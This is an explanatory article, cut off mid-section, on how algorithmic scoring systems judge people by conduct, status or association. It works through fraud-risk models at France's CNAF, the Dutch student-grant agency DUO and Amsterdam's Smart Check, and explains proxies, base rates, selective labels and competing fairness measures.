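# Conduct-based and status-based criteria in AI decisions about people

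## What it means to judge people by conduct, status or association

Government agencies, employers, online platforms and armies use AI systems to help make decisions about people, such as whose benefit claim to investigate, whose post to remove or whom to interview. These decisions can rest on different kinds of grounds. Suppose a woman applies for housing benefit. The office could reject her application because she declared a false income. It could reject it because she is a single mother, or a foreign national, and past claims from people like her often contained errors. Or it could reject it because she filled in the form with the help of an agency that had submitted fraudulent claims for other clients.

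The false income is a matter of conduct, single motherhood and nationality are matters of status, and the link to the agency is a matter of association. More exactly:

- A *conduct criterion* is a ground for a decision that consists in something the person did or failed to do.
- A *status criterion* is a ground that consists in what the person is: a trait, group membership, rank, credential or role. A role is a kind of status that carries permissions or duties, such as nurse, journalist or security tester.
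- An *association criterion* is a ground that consists in the person's links to other people or organizations.

The difference matters to the applicant because it determines how she can respond. If the office alleges that she made a false declaration, she can show her payslips. If it refuses her because she is a single mother, payslips won't help, since the office is right that she is one. If it refuses her because of her link to the agency, she would have to explain what other people did, which she may know nothing about.

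Many systems deliberately combine these kinds of criteria. In *Differences That Make a Difference*, the philosopher Wilfried Hinsch describes profiling as the use of visible group features, such as age or gender, to predict individual conduct that can't be observed yet. An employer who expects women to leave leadership posts early is guessing conduct from status, and an ambitious candidate who never considered leaving will object, "Don't judge me by my group!" Whether it is morally acceptable to hold group statistics against her is a separate dispute.

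### Borderline cases

A criminal record begins with conduct but can outlast it by decades. An employer who rejects everyone with a record, whatever the offence and however long ago, is treating "ex-offender" as a status. Arrests are weaker evidence of conduct than convictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that arrests depend on policing as well as crime, so a group that the police watch more closely can collect more arrests for the same behaviour.

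A degree is a status, even though its holder had to pass examinations to get it. An address is mostly a status too, since it shows where someone lives and, in a segregated city, which group they probably belong to. But when a rule is about residence itself, a claimant who declares a flat she does not live in can be judged by her conduct.

A person's job can change what an act amounts to. A nurse who opens a patient's file is working, while a hospital porter who opens the same file is probably snooping. The rule against snooping is about conduct, but applying it requires knowing the person's status. Travel history also records conduct, but it can reflect status and association. Someone who flies to Morocco every summer may be visiting her parents, so a system that scores those flights could be picking up national origin and family ties.

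A fact such as a criminal conviction can be a conduct or a status criterion, depending on why it counts. An employer who won't let someone with a drink-driving conviction drive a school bus because of what they did at the wheel is judging conduct, while a landlord who refuses to rent the same person a flat because he wants no "criminals" in the building is judging status.

### Rule, label and features

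In a system that learns from data, a criterion can enter at three places. The *rule* is what the decision should be based on. The *label* is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. A *feature* is a piece of input data that the model uses to predict the label.

To train a model, developers collect past cases with a known outcome, say 10,000 benefit files, each labelled "overpaid" or "not overpaid". Each file also contains features, such as income and household size. A training procedure searches for weights on these features that produce high totals for the overpaid files and low totals for the others. The model then applies the same weights to a new, unlabelled file to produce a score. The procedure gives weight to features that help predict the label, without testing whether they have anything to do with the rule.

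A model always judges a person by comparison with others. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of an excellent driver who pays more to insure a red sports car because other owners of such cars crash them. Some insurers offer a black box that records how the customer drives, which replaces a feature about the car with features about conduct. This is better for the careful driver, but the insurer still has to compare her recordings with those of other drivers to set her premium.

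Labels can be flawed even when the features are sound. The same chapter discusses police models that predict arrests rather than crimes, because nobody has a complete record of crimes. A related problem is *selective labels*, where outcomes are known only for the people somebody chose to check. If inspectors have mostly visited single mothers, most of the recorded errors will be theirs.

France's national family-benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), uses a system with a conduct rule, a fairly good label and mostly status features. The agency's local offices pay 13.8 million households a month. Every month it scores claimants for the risk of overpayment, and inspectors work from a list ranked by score. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) documents the model it introduced in January 2026.

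Claimants must declare their income, work and household correctly. The label marks an overpayment that totals at least €600 and runs for at least six months. The agency took its labels from audits of 12,000 randomly drawn files, 18% of which contained such an overpayment. Drawing files at random avoids selective labels, but the label does not distinguish lies from mistakes, so a claimant who misread the form counts the same as one who hid a job.

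The features mostly describe the household's circumstances. The model is a logistic regression, which works with odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence. Each feature multiplies the odds by a fixed number, the odds ratio, other things being equal. Some of the values for the period since the agency began to pre-fill income declarations are these:

| Feature | Odds ratio | Share of such files in the sample with the overpayment |
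|---|---|---|
| Partner does not work | 1.3 | 29% |
| Child over 19 in the household | 2.1 | 32% |
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.6 | 42% |
| Legal guardian manages the file | 0.3 | 6% |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.4 | 4% |
| Repeated, unverified downward corrections of pre-filled income | 2.9 | 48% |

A non-working partner, a grown child at home and a large in-work benefit together multiply a family's odds by 1.3 × 2.1 × 2.6, or about seven. If the family's other features put the risk at 10%, these three raise it to about 44%. None of the three is a false declaration, and two of them concern the partner or the child, so using them comes close to judging by association.

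CNAF has an explanation for why each feature predicts errors. For instance, claimants forget to report that a partner has gone back to work, and a guardian helps with the paperwork. These explanations are sensible, but 71% of the sampled households with a non-working partner had no such overpayment, and the share with one was below half in every category the agency lists.

Only the last row of the table is clearly about something the claimant did with a declaration. The agency excluded other "behaviour" data, such as log-ins and phone calls, on ethical grounds, along with past checks and disputes. The exclusion is easy to defend, since how often somebody phones the office is poor evidence of a false declaration anyway. But it means that most of the remaining data describes claimants' circumstances.

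La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, and fourteen other organizations challenged the scoring before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The agency argued that it needs these facts to calculate benefits. La Quadrature du Net replied in its *Mémoire en observations* (2026) that calculating a family's benefit from its situation does not treat the family worse than others, whereas selecting it for a check on the same basis does. The challengers are right on that narrow point, since a fact can be necessary for calculating a benefit without being a reason for suspicion. The agency's better argument is that it has few inspectors and that random checks would find fewer overpayments.

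### Proxies, and why deleting a column is not enough

The French agency left gender, address and nationality out of its model. This precaution is common but weak by itself, because the model may still include *proxies*, which are features that stand in for something else because they are correlated with it.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank that trains a model on twenty years of loans, with no data on skin colour or ethnicity. The model learns that people from a certain postcode often defaulted. If the postcode correlates with ethnic origin, the bank will refuse one group more often than another. Researchers call this "redundant encoding". The other columns still contain the omitted information, and training gives them weight as long as they help to predict the label. A person's associations can also contain such information.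 The same work cites the finding that the share of a user's friends who identify as gay men correlates strongly with the user's own orientation.

Some proxies are single features, such as a first name on a CV, which usually reveals gender. Others work only in combination, like the many small items in a browsing history, which is why *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes simply removing sensitive columns as ineffective. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) calls the two types simple and complex proxies. An auditor who tests the columns one at a time can find a simple proxy but miss a complex one.

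The French model is a probable example. Its final version kept no feature about disability benefits, yet families who receive the allowance for a disabled child are over-represented among the top 5% of scores, according to an internal study cited by La Quadrature du Net. One likely reason is that the allowance increases a family's total benefits, and a higher total raises the score.

People disagree about how closely a feature must correlate with a protected trait to count as a proxy for it. If a hiring model marks down graduates of women's colleges, nearly everyone it marks down is a woman, but most women studied elsewhere, so many of the applicants it spares are women too. Partly for a similar reason, the US Supreme Court declined in 1979 to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex, although almost all veterans were men. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two alternatives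 to measuring the overlap. On the first, a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because it correlates with the protected trait. A ZIP code used in lending would not qualify, since it also tracks wealth. On the second, a feature's status depends on how the correlation arose, so a ZIP code is a proxy for race where housing discrimination produced the correlation. Correlation alone is enough for finding out what a system used, but the stricter accounts matter when somebody has to decide whether the use was wrong.

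### Base rates and wrong flags

Even a fairly accurate model will flag many innocent people if the property it is meant to detect is rare. The *base rate* is the share of a population that has the property. If 3% of 100,000 claimants cheat, and a model flags 80% of the cheats and 10% of everyone else, it will flag 2,400 cheats and 9,700 innocent people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
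| Cheats | 2,400 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Honest people | 9,700 | 87,300 | 97,000 |
| Total | 12,100 | 87,900 | 100,000 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the property whom the model flags, here 9,700 out of 97,000, or 10%. The *false discovery rate* is the share of flagged people who do not have the property, here 9,700 out of 12,100, or about 80%. An agency can therefore truthfully report that its model wrongly flags only one honest person in ten, even though four in five of the people it investigates are honest. Usage varies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the second quantity the "false positive rate", so readers may need to check which denominator a published figure uses.

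In general, if *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of cheats the model catches and *f* the false positive rate, the false discovery rate is (1 − *b*)*f* / [(1 − *b*)*f* + *bt*]. If the base rate rises from 3% to 18%, the share of the model's flags that are wrong falls from 80% to about 36%. If the base rate stays at 3% and the false positive rate is cut to 1%, that share falls to about 29%. Overall accuracy does not show how often flags are wrong. The model in the table classifies 89.7% of claimants correctly, while a rule of never flagging anyone would classify 97% correctly.

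These rates also depend on what counts as a hit. CNAF built the French score to find overpayments, including honest ones. It reports that 7% of the checks the score prompted in 2024, under the previous model, ended in a finding of fraud. Treating a high score as a sign of dishonesty would have been wrong in the other 93%.

When the features are based on status, the 9,700 are mostly the honest members of whichever groups score high, rather than a random sample of honest people.

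### Questions to put to a system

Five questions bring out how a given system judges people:

- What was the rule?
- What did the system actually use?
- How good were the labels?
- Whom did it wrongly flag?
- Could those people contest the decision, or change what led to it?

To contest a decision, people need to know something about how it was made. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the French agency published its current model in January 2026 but had earlier refused to disclose the code of the version then in use. People also need a way to record their objection. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an assessor who recorded that an amputee had no foot problems. The form, which determined eligibility for a state-funded carer, had no place to record the amputation.

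A person's ability to change the outcome depends heavily on the kind of criterion. Nobody can change their country of birth. Moving to a neighbourhood with a better credit record is possible in principle, but most of the people who would need to do it can't. A claimant can correct a declaration. But people can also game features that are easy to change, just as a school can raise test scores by drilling pupils on the test without teaching them more of the subject. An agency that wants people to be able to change their outcomes has to find conduct features that are hard to fake, and these tend to cost more to collect than an age or a postcode.

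## Dutch student grants: fraud scores built on school type, age and address

From 2012 to 2023 the Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), the agency that pays Dutch student grants, looked for fraud using a student's type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. DUO pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. In 2024 the difference for a vocational student was about €206 a month. The rule DUO was enforcing concerned conduct, since a student broke it by claiming the higher grant while living at home.

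The checks grew out of a newspaper report in 2009 that students were abusing the grant. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*, parliament changed the law in 2011 so that DUO could visit students at home and fine them. The change also lowered the burden of proof, so that DUO had to show only that it was "plausible" that a student did not live at her registered address, rather than that she lived with her parents.

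### How the score worked

DUO gave every student with the higher grant between 0 and 180 points. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula:

risk score = education factor × (points for distance and age + correction)

The education factor was 1.2 for the two lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two upper levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Distance and age together gave between 5 and 120 points, with more for younger students and for shorter distances. The correction added up to 30 points, depending on when the student had registered as living away and on mismatches between DUO's records and the municipality's. Without a correction, a student aged 23 or 24 scored as follows:

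| Distance to parents | Lower vocational | Upper vocational | Higher professional | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same postcode | 120 | 110 | 100 | 80 |
| Up to 1 km | 90 | 83 | 75 | 60 |
| 2–5 km | 66 | 61 | 55 | 44 |
| 10–20 km | 30 | 28 | 25 | 20 |
| More than 50 km | 12 | 11 | 10 | 8 |

A score of 80 or more meant "very high" risk, 60–79 "high", 40–59 "medium", 20–39 "low" and 1–19 "very low". Students whose parents' address DUO did not know scored 0 and were classed as "unknown". Both "very high" and "high" counted as high risk. A 23-year-old vocational student living 2–5 km from their parents was therefore high risk, while a university student of the same age living at the same distance was not.

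The Dutch cabinet told parliament in March 2024 that the model had never used nationality or other data on origin and involved no machine learning. Its designers relied on what they called experience and common sense. So there was no training label, and nobody had tested the weights against known fraud cases before using them.

Of the three features, only the distance between a student's registered address and her parents' looks like evidence of conduct. The offence is declaring one address while living at another, and a student who lives with her parents may find it easiest to register with a friend or relative nearby. Distance also had by far the most influence on the score, as the table shows. But it describes only where the two addresses are, and the rule allows a student to rent a room two streets from her parents.

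Education and age are statuses. DUO included them because it believed that vocational students and younger students more often live at home. This is a poor reason, because a student who lives at home and claims the lower grant has done nothing wrong. DUO needed to know whether vocational students who claimed the higher grant were more often lying. Its internal investigation later found that the statistical link between education type and misuse was too weak to justify the criterion.

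### From the score to the home visit

Caseworkers went down a list for each region in order of score, looked up more information and picked by hand which students to visit. According to Amnesty International, they looked for students who were registered with a relative, had a long journey to school, or lived in a home with many residents for its floor area. It says they passed over students who lived alone, with a partner, in student housing or in a care institution.

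Registration with a relative is an association criterion, because it counts against a student based on who she lives with. The criterion has some basis, since a grandmother is more likely than a stranger to let a student register at her address without living there, but she is also more likely to take in a student who needs a room.

Outside inspectors made about 24,000 unannounced visits between 2012 and 2022. They could ask to see clothes and toiletries, and if they could not carry out a visit, they questioned the neighbours. Mohammed Elazizi had moved in with his uncle to help care for his grandmother. Inspectors visited four times during the day, when he was often out at his internship or driving a taxi. Three neighbours said they had never seen "a student" there. DUO withdrew his grant and fined him. In two separate cases, a court upheld the withdrawal, for which DUO only had to show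 it was plausible that he did not live there, and cancelled the fine, for which DUO had to prove it. A case recorded as "misuse" could therefore be one that DUO was unable to prove.

### The disparities

In June 2023, two years after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government, journalists reported on 376 students whom 32 lawyers had represented against DUO. Of these students, 367 had a migration background. The education minister stopped the scoring immediately. However, the lawyers' clients were not a representative sample of the students DUO checked, and DUO had no data on students' origins to confirm or refute the report.

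Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, did have such data. It supplied DUO with counts of students by origin at each stage of the process, without identifying anyone. A non-profit auditor analysed them in Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). A student has a "non-European migration background" in this audit if they or a parent were born outside Europe. The figures for 2014 are the most complete, because students at every level of education still received the grant then:

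| Stage | Students | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the higher grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Scored as high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Visited at home | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, nothing found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visited, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

The audit compares students with a non-European background to students of Dutch origin, who were born in the Netherlands to two parents born there. The score labelled students with a non-European background high risk 2.0 times as often. Caseworkers selected them for a visit 6.2 times as often, and they were 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found nothing.

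The doubling came from education and distance. Students with a non-European background made up 63.3% of students in lower vocational education but 13.2% of university students. They made up 42.1% of students who lived within a kilometre of their parents (but not in the same postcode) and 11.1% of those who lived more than 50 km away. They were also older on average, and older students scored fewer points, which lowered their scores slightly but not enough to offset the effects of education and distance.

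Most of the disparity arose after scoring, when caseworkers selected students. Among high-risk students, they picked those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Among students with a known score below 60, the ratio was 1.8. Part of the gap among high-risk students may arise because the category covers scores from 60 to 180, and students with a non-European background were more common at the top of that range, where caseworkers started. But this can hardly account for a ratio of 5.5.

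Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice in individual officials and did not investigate how the gap arose. It mentions the work instructions, such as the exemption for student housing, as one possible source. That seems plausible if students of Dutch origin more often live in student houses and other students more often live with relatives, but the audit has no figures on this.

The results for 2019 suggest that the score was not the only cause of the disparity. By then most recipients were vocational students, because the government had abolished the grant for new students in higher education in 2015. Students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be classified as high risk. One reason is that many who had themselves migrated, including refugees, fell into the "unknown" category because DUO had no address for their parents. Yet caseworkers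 selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often. An auditor who examined only the algorithm that year could have cleared it and missed the disparity in who got a visit.

### Selective labels

If 86.3% of the students DUO caught had a non-European background, it is tempting to conclude that this group cheats more. But DUO's labels were selective, since it had chosen whom to check. Suppose that two groups of 10,000 students cheat at exactly the same rate, 5%, and that inspectors check one group much more than the other:

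| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Actual cheats | 500 | 500 |
| Students checked | 620 | 100 |
| Cheats found | 31 | 5 |
| Honest students checked | 589 | 95 |
| Cheats not found | 469 | 495 |

Group A accounts for 31 of the 36 known cheats, or 86%, although its members cheat no more often than those of group B. If the agency trained a model on these records and treated unchecked students as honest, the model would rate members of group A as 6.2 times as likely to cheat as members of group B. The agency would then send even more inspectors to group A, and their findings would seem to confirm the model's scores.

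In this example, dividing the number of cheats found by the number of students checked corrects the comparison, giving 5% for both groups. This works only if the students checked are typical of their group. Suppose that group A contains a subgroup of 1,000 students, 200 of whom cheat, and that inspectors make all 620 checks there. They will find about 124 cheats, a hit rate of 20%, compared with 5% in group B, even though the two groups as a whole still cheat equally often.

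DUO's real figures are harder to interpret than the first example because the hit rates differed widely between groups. The counts in the audit imply that about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background ended in a finding of misuse, compared with about 17% of visits to everyone else. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings among students with a non-European background mostly to excessive checking. That explains the number of findings, but not why a larger share of visits ended in one.

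Perhaps misuse was more common in this group. Perhaps the caseworkers' criteria picked out cheats more accurately there, as in the pocket example. Or perhaps inspectors and DUO were quicker to conclude that such a student did not live at the address. Neighbours asked about "a student", for example, may not think of a young man who drives a taxi. Objections to DUO's findings succeeded equally often whatever the student's origin. This is only weak evidence against the last explanation, because students who objected still faced the low burden of proof.

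The hit rates also mean that two measures of wrongful checking give opposite results. Students with a non-European background were three times as likely to get a needless visit, but a smaller share of their visits were needless, about 40% against 83%. Which measure matters more depends on how one defines fairness, a dispute Amsterdam also faced with its own fraud model.

Random checks could show whether one group misused the grant more than others. DUO's random samples found misuse in 3.6% of cases in 2014 and 3.8% in 2017. The samples were large enough to give a rough overall rate, but Algorithm Audit judged them too small to compare groups. It therefore concluded that nobody could tell from the available data whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often.

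DUO would need a large random sample to compare cheating rates between groups. A random sample of 1,000 students would include about 220 with a non-European background. If 3.6% of them cheated, inspectors would find about eight cases. With so few cases, the true rate in the group could lie anywhere between about 2% and 7%. Even if one group cheated twice as often as the other, at 6% against 3%, DUO would need about 2,600 random visits for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is nearly as many as all the visits in the 2014 data.

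### Looking for bias without data on ethnicity

Most organizations can't ask a national statistics office to match their files with population records, and European privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity. The consultancy PwC, which examined DUO's checks for the education ministry, had only migration statistics by postcode. It concluded that DUO had very likely targeted students with a migration background disproportionately, but couldn't measure by how much.

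Holstege and colleagues tested another approach on the DUO data. Their tool searches for groups of similar people whom an algorithm treats differently, without being told in advance which groups to look for. It starts with all students in one cluster and splits it in two, putting students with similar education, age and distance together. It keeps the split if at least one part has at least as high a share of high-risk students as the whole and neither part is too small. It then repeats this on the cluster in which the high-risk label varies most. To guard against chance patterns, Holstege and colleagues formed the clusters on 80% of the data and tested the differences on the remaining 20%.

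For 2014, without the students in the "unknown" category, the tool returned three clusters:

| Cluster | Students | High risk | Estimated non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

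The researchers did not use the figures in the last column for the clustering. They estimated them afterwards from the Statistics Netherlands counts to check whether the cluster with the most high-risk students matched the group that the earlier audit had identified, and it did.

This result is weaker than it may sound, because DUO computed the high-risk label from education, age and distance, and the tool then clustered students on the same three features. The finding that vocational students living near their parents scored high therefore nearly repeats the scoring table. The link with migration background, which made the pattern legally serious, still came from the statistics office. The method would be more useful for a model too complicated to read off a table, though even then, as the researchers acknowledge, it can only suggest a group for people to investigate. The analysis also covered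 only the score, while the larger disparities arose in the manual selection.

### Refunds and random checks

The minister apologized in March 2024 for indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. In October the district court of Overijssel ruled in one student's case that DUO had selected the student for a check in a discriminatory way and so could not use the evidence from it, regardless of whether the student had lived at the address.

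In November the Dutch data protection authority reached a similar view of the algorithm. According to the trade magazine Computable, it found that DUO had no objective justification for its criteria, which made its processing of students' data discriminatory and unlawful. Amnesty International argues that the education factor also discriminated by socio-economic status, which the government has not acknowledged.

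The minister expected other decisions to fail in court for the same reason as the one in Overijssel. That same month the government decided to reverse every financial penalty resulting from the risk-based checks since 2012, and set aside €61 million. LINDA.'s *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug* reported that more than 10,000 students qualified. The reversal covers everyone penalized after these checks, including students who really did live with their parents. DUO began the repayments in September 2025, and in April 2026 the education ministry wrote to parliament about compensation for further harm (Ministerie van OCW, 2026).

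When the minister stopped the scoring in 2023, DUO had to choose students at random. Random selection spreads the visits evenly over all groups, but most visits find nothing. Algorithm Audit's *Kwantitatieve en kwalitatieve analyse CUB-proces*, the auditor's first report on the case, called the old profile "effective". In 2014, checks based on the profile found misuse in 38.9% of cases, compared with 3.6% in that year's random sample. At those rates, DUO needs about 28 random visits to find one case of misuse, compared with fewer than three using the profile. Random selection therefore subjects more honest students to an intrusive, unannounced inspection of their cupboards for each case of misuse it finds.

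The ministry cited the comparison as a reason to return to "risk-based" checks. But the comparison is between random selection and the whole process, including the caseworkers' research, so it does not show that scoring students by education or age helped. The ministry also cited random checks since the summer of 2023, which had found misuse in only 0.54% of cases. As Amnesty International notes, DUO had by then begun to let students explain themselves after a visit, before it decided. Some of the drop may therefore reflect fewer wrong findings. The population also changed that September, when students in higher education regained the grant.

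A state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government in 2026 to stop using data-driven profiling and either draw random samples or check everyone. According to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026), a university newspaper article, the commission argued that these alternatives are easier to explain and spare the state the cost of repairing the damage later. In the commission's view, an agency that still wants to profile people should first have to show that profiling is necessary and proportionate, and test it for discriminatory effects.

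A reasonable compromise might be for DUO to choose some of its visits at random every year, much as the French benefits agency drew random files to train its model. DUO could then measure how common misuse is and drop any criterion that does not predict it. A cheaper improvement would be to ask students for evidence about the address itself. In October 2023 the minister announced a small pilot in which students could send in documents before a visit, which DUO could call off if the documents were convincing. As of June 2026 DUO was still building a new selection system, and the minister had promised an independent review before it goes into use.

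## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a fraud model that left out demographic data

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), a machine-learning model to pick welfare applications for investigation. The model did not use the applicant's gender, nationality, age or postcode. Unlike DUO, the city tested its model for bias before using it, and also measured the bias of its own caseworkers. It tried the model on live applications in 2023 and abandoned it that November because it could not rule out discrimination.

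A caseworker in Amsterdam screens every welfare application and sends suspicious ones to the enforcement department. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced, which can delay money the applicant needs. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city policy adviser in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check was meant to eventually take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases, saving €2.4 million a year and sparing up to 125 people from debt collection.

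### Fifteen features

The model used 15 features. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a national list of government algorithms, gives them only by category, while the Pulitzer Center story names a few individually. The table sorts the features. A circumstance is a fact about someone's situation, such as their savings. It is closer to a status than to conduct, but it changes more easily than nationality does.

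| Input | Kind of criterion |
|---|---|
| Earlier applications for benefits | Conduct, though lawful |
| Earlier receipt of benefits | Circumstance |
| Total assets | Circumstance |
| Income | Circumstance |
| Number of addresses on file | Circumstance, resulting partly from conduct (moving house) |
| Home address and housing situation | Circumstance, and a possible proxy for status |

The city was looking for false statements on the form, and none of these is one. Some are obviously relevant to the decision, since a welfare office can't decide whether someone qualifies without knowing their income and assets. But in *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the city itself lists income and socio-economic class among the attributes on which discrimination is prohibited or highly undesirable. So the model left out demographic data only in a fairly narrow sense.

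The model's initial variables included age. In late 2021 the city presented its plans to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. The council objected that treating year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory, and the developers removed it along with other variables. The council still wanted the project stopped. In a March 2022 letter, it called the model "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

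### From features to a score

Smart Check was an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Training begins by giving every past case the same score. The procedure then takes one feature, say the number of addresses, and makes a small correction to the scores that brings them closer to the labels. It does the same for the next feature, and goes round all of them many times. The corrections for one feature add up to a curve, which shows how much each possible value raises or lowers the risk. For a new applicant, the model reads one value off each curve and adds them to a baseline:

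total = baseline + curve₁(addresses) + curve₂(assets) + … + curve₁₅(last feature)

The total is the logarithm of the odds, and the formula 1 / (1 + e^−total) turns it into a score between 0 and 1. Models of this type can also include terms for pairs of features. The French benefits model is simpler because each of its features multiplies the odds by one fixed number. In this type of model, a feature's curve can, for example, rise from one address to three and then level off.

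Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56, equivalent to a total of about 0.24. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an applicant starts from a baseline of −0.3 and gets +0.5 for earlier benefits, −0.2 for assets, +0.4 for having had several addresses, and nothing from the other features. The total is 0.4 and the score is 0.60, so the model flags the application. If the applicant had had only one address and this added zero, the score would be 0.50 and the model would not flag it.

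A caseworker can therefore see exactly which features caused an application to be flagged. This is an advantage over a model that nobody can interpret, and it would help an applicant contest the flag. But the curves don't show whether the labels used to train the model were reliable.

### A label based on suspicion

The city took the model's training label, "worth investigating", from about 3,400 past investigations in which its own employees had judged whether there was something to look into. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical account by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If employees had more readily judged a foreign applicant's file suspicious, the model would learn their suspicion as if it were a fact about the applicant.

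These were also selective labels, like DUO's, because they covered only people whom someone had chosen to investigate. More than half of the training cases counted as worth investigating, while in ordinary work caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on those cases and used in ordinary work will tend to flag too many people, and this became a problem in the pilot.

### The first test and its two answers

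In May 2022 the city ran the first version on applications from the preceding year. Staff reinvestigated the applications that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later obtained the model's error rates for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
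| Wrong flags as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrong flags as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The first three rows suggest that the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, and the last that it was biased against Dutch ones. The reason is easier to see in counts, which follow from the percentages:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
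|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating, flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Worth investigating, not flagged | 243 | 261 |
| Not worth investigating, flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Not worth investigating, not flagged | 226 | 393 |

The model flagged 177 of the 403 non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong (44%), compared with 137 of 530 such Dutch applicants (26%). Non-Dutch applicants therefore had more reason to complain. But an investigator who opened a flagged file was more likely to find nothing wrong if the applicant was Dutch, because 137 of the 346 flags on Dutch applicants were mistaken (40%), compared with 177 of the 531 on non-Dutch applicants (33%).

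The two measures diverge because the base rates differ. By the city's labels, 60% of the non-Dutch cases and 47% of the Dutch ones were worth investigating. Let *b* be this base rate, *t* the share of those cases that the model catches and *d* the false discovery rate. Rearranging the earlier formula for the false discovery rate gives

false positive rate = *t* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × *d*/(1 − *d*)

If a model caught half of the cases worth investigating in each group, and 36% of its flags in each group were wrong, its false positive rate would be about 42% for non-Dutch applicants, whose base rate is 60%, and 25% for Dutch applicants, whose base rate is 47%. This gap is close to the one in the real test. Closing it while keeping the flags equally reliable for both groups would require catching a smaller share of the non-Dutch cases worth investigating, or a larger share of the Dutch ones.

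Lighthouse Reports overstates this when it says that reducing bias on one measure is mathematically guaranteed to increase it on another. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, and a perfect one would wrongly flag no one in either group. The formula shows only that a model can't be equal on all three quantities if it makes mistakes and the groups have different base rates.

The city had to choose which measure to equalize, and it chose the false positive share so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. It argued that the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency. The choice is reasonable given what an investigation does to people, but it has an odd effect on applicants who had nothing to investigate. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, it would flag 37% of these applicants in the non-Dutch group and 28% in the Dutch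 group, because they make up a smaller share of the non-Dutch group.

All of these measures also depend on the labels being correct. If investigators were too quick to judge non-Dutch files suspicious, the real base rate in that group was below 60%, and some of the 354 "correct" flags were wrong. The false discovery rate would then understate the harm to non-Dutch applicants, and no fairness measure calculated from the same labels would reveal this.

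### The caseworkers had the opposite bias

By the city's chosen measure, the first version was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then ran the same kind of test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

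This is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation of biased models, that they copy the bias of the people who produced the data. A model that simply copied these caseworkers' choices would have been biased against women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers were. Copying human bias is still a sensible concern, and Sennay Ghebreab, scientific director of the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, which the city consulted, described that danger to reporters.

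Selective labels could explain the reversal. Caseworkers may have sent Dutch applicants to the investigators on weaker grounds than others, in which case a larger share of the investigated Dutch files would have been clean. A model trained on those files would learn to associate traits common among Dutch applicants, such as a certain housing situation, with low risk, and would flag Dutch applicants less often. This is only a guess, but it fits the lower base rate among the Dutch cases.

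### Reweighting the training data

The developers tried to remove the bias by *reweighting*, which makes some training cases count for more than others. Among people worth investigating, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. Among people not worth investigating, they did the reverse.

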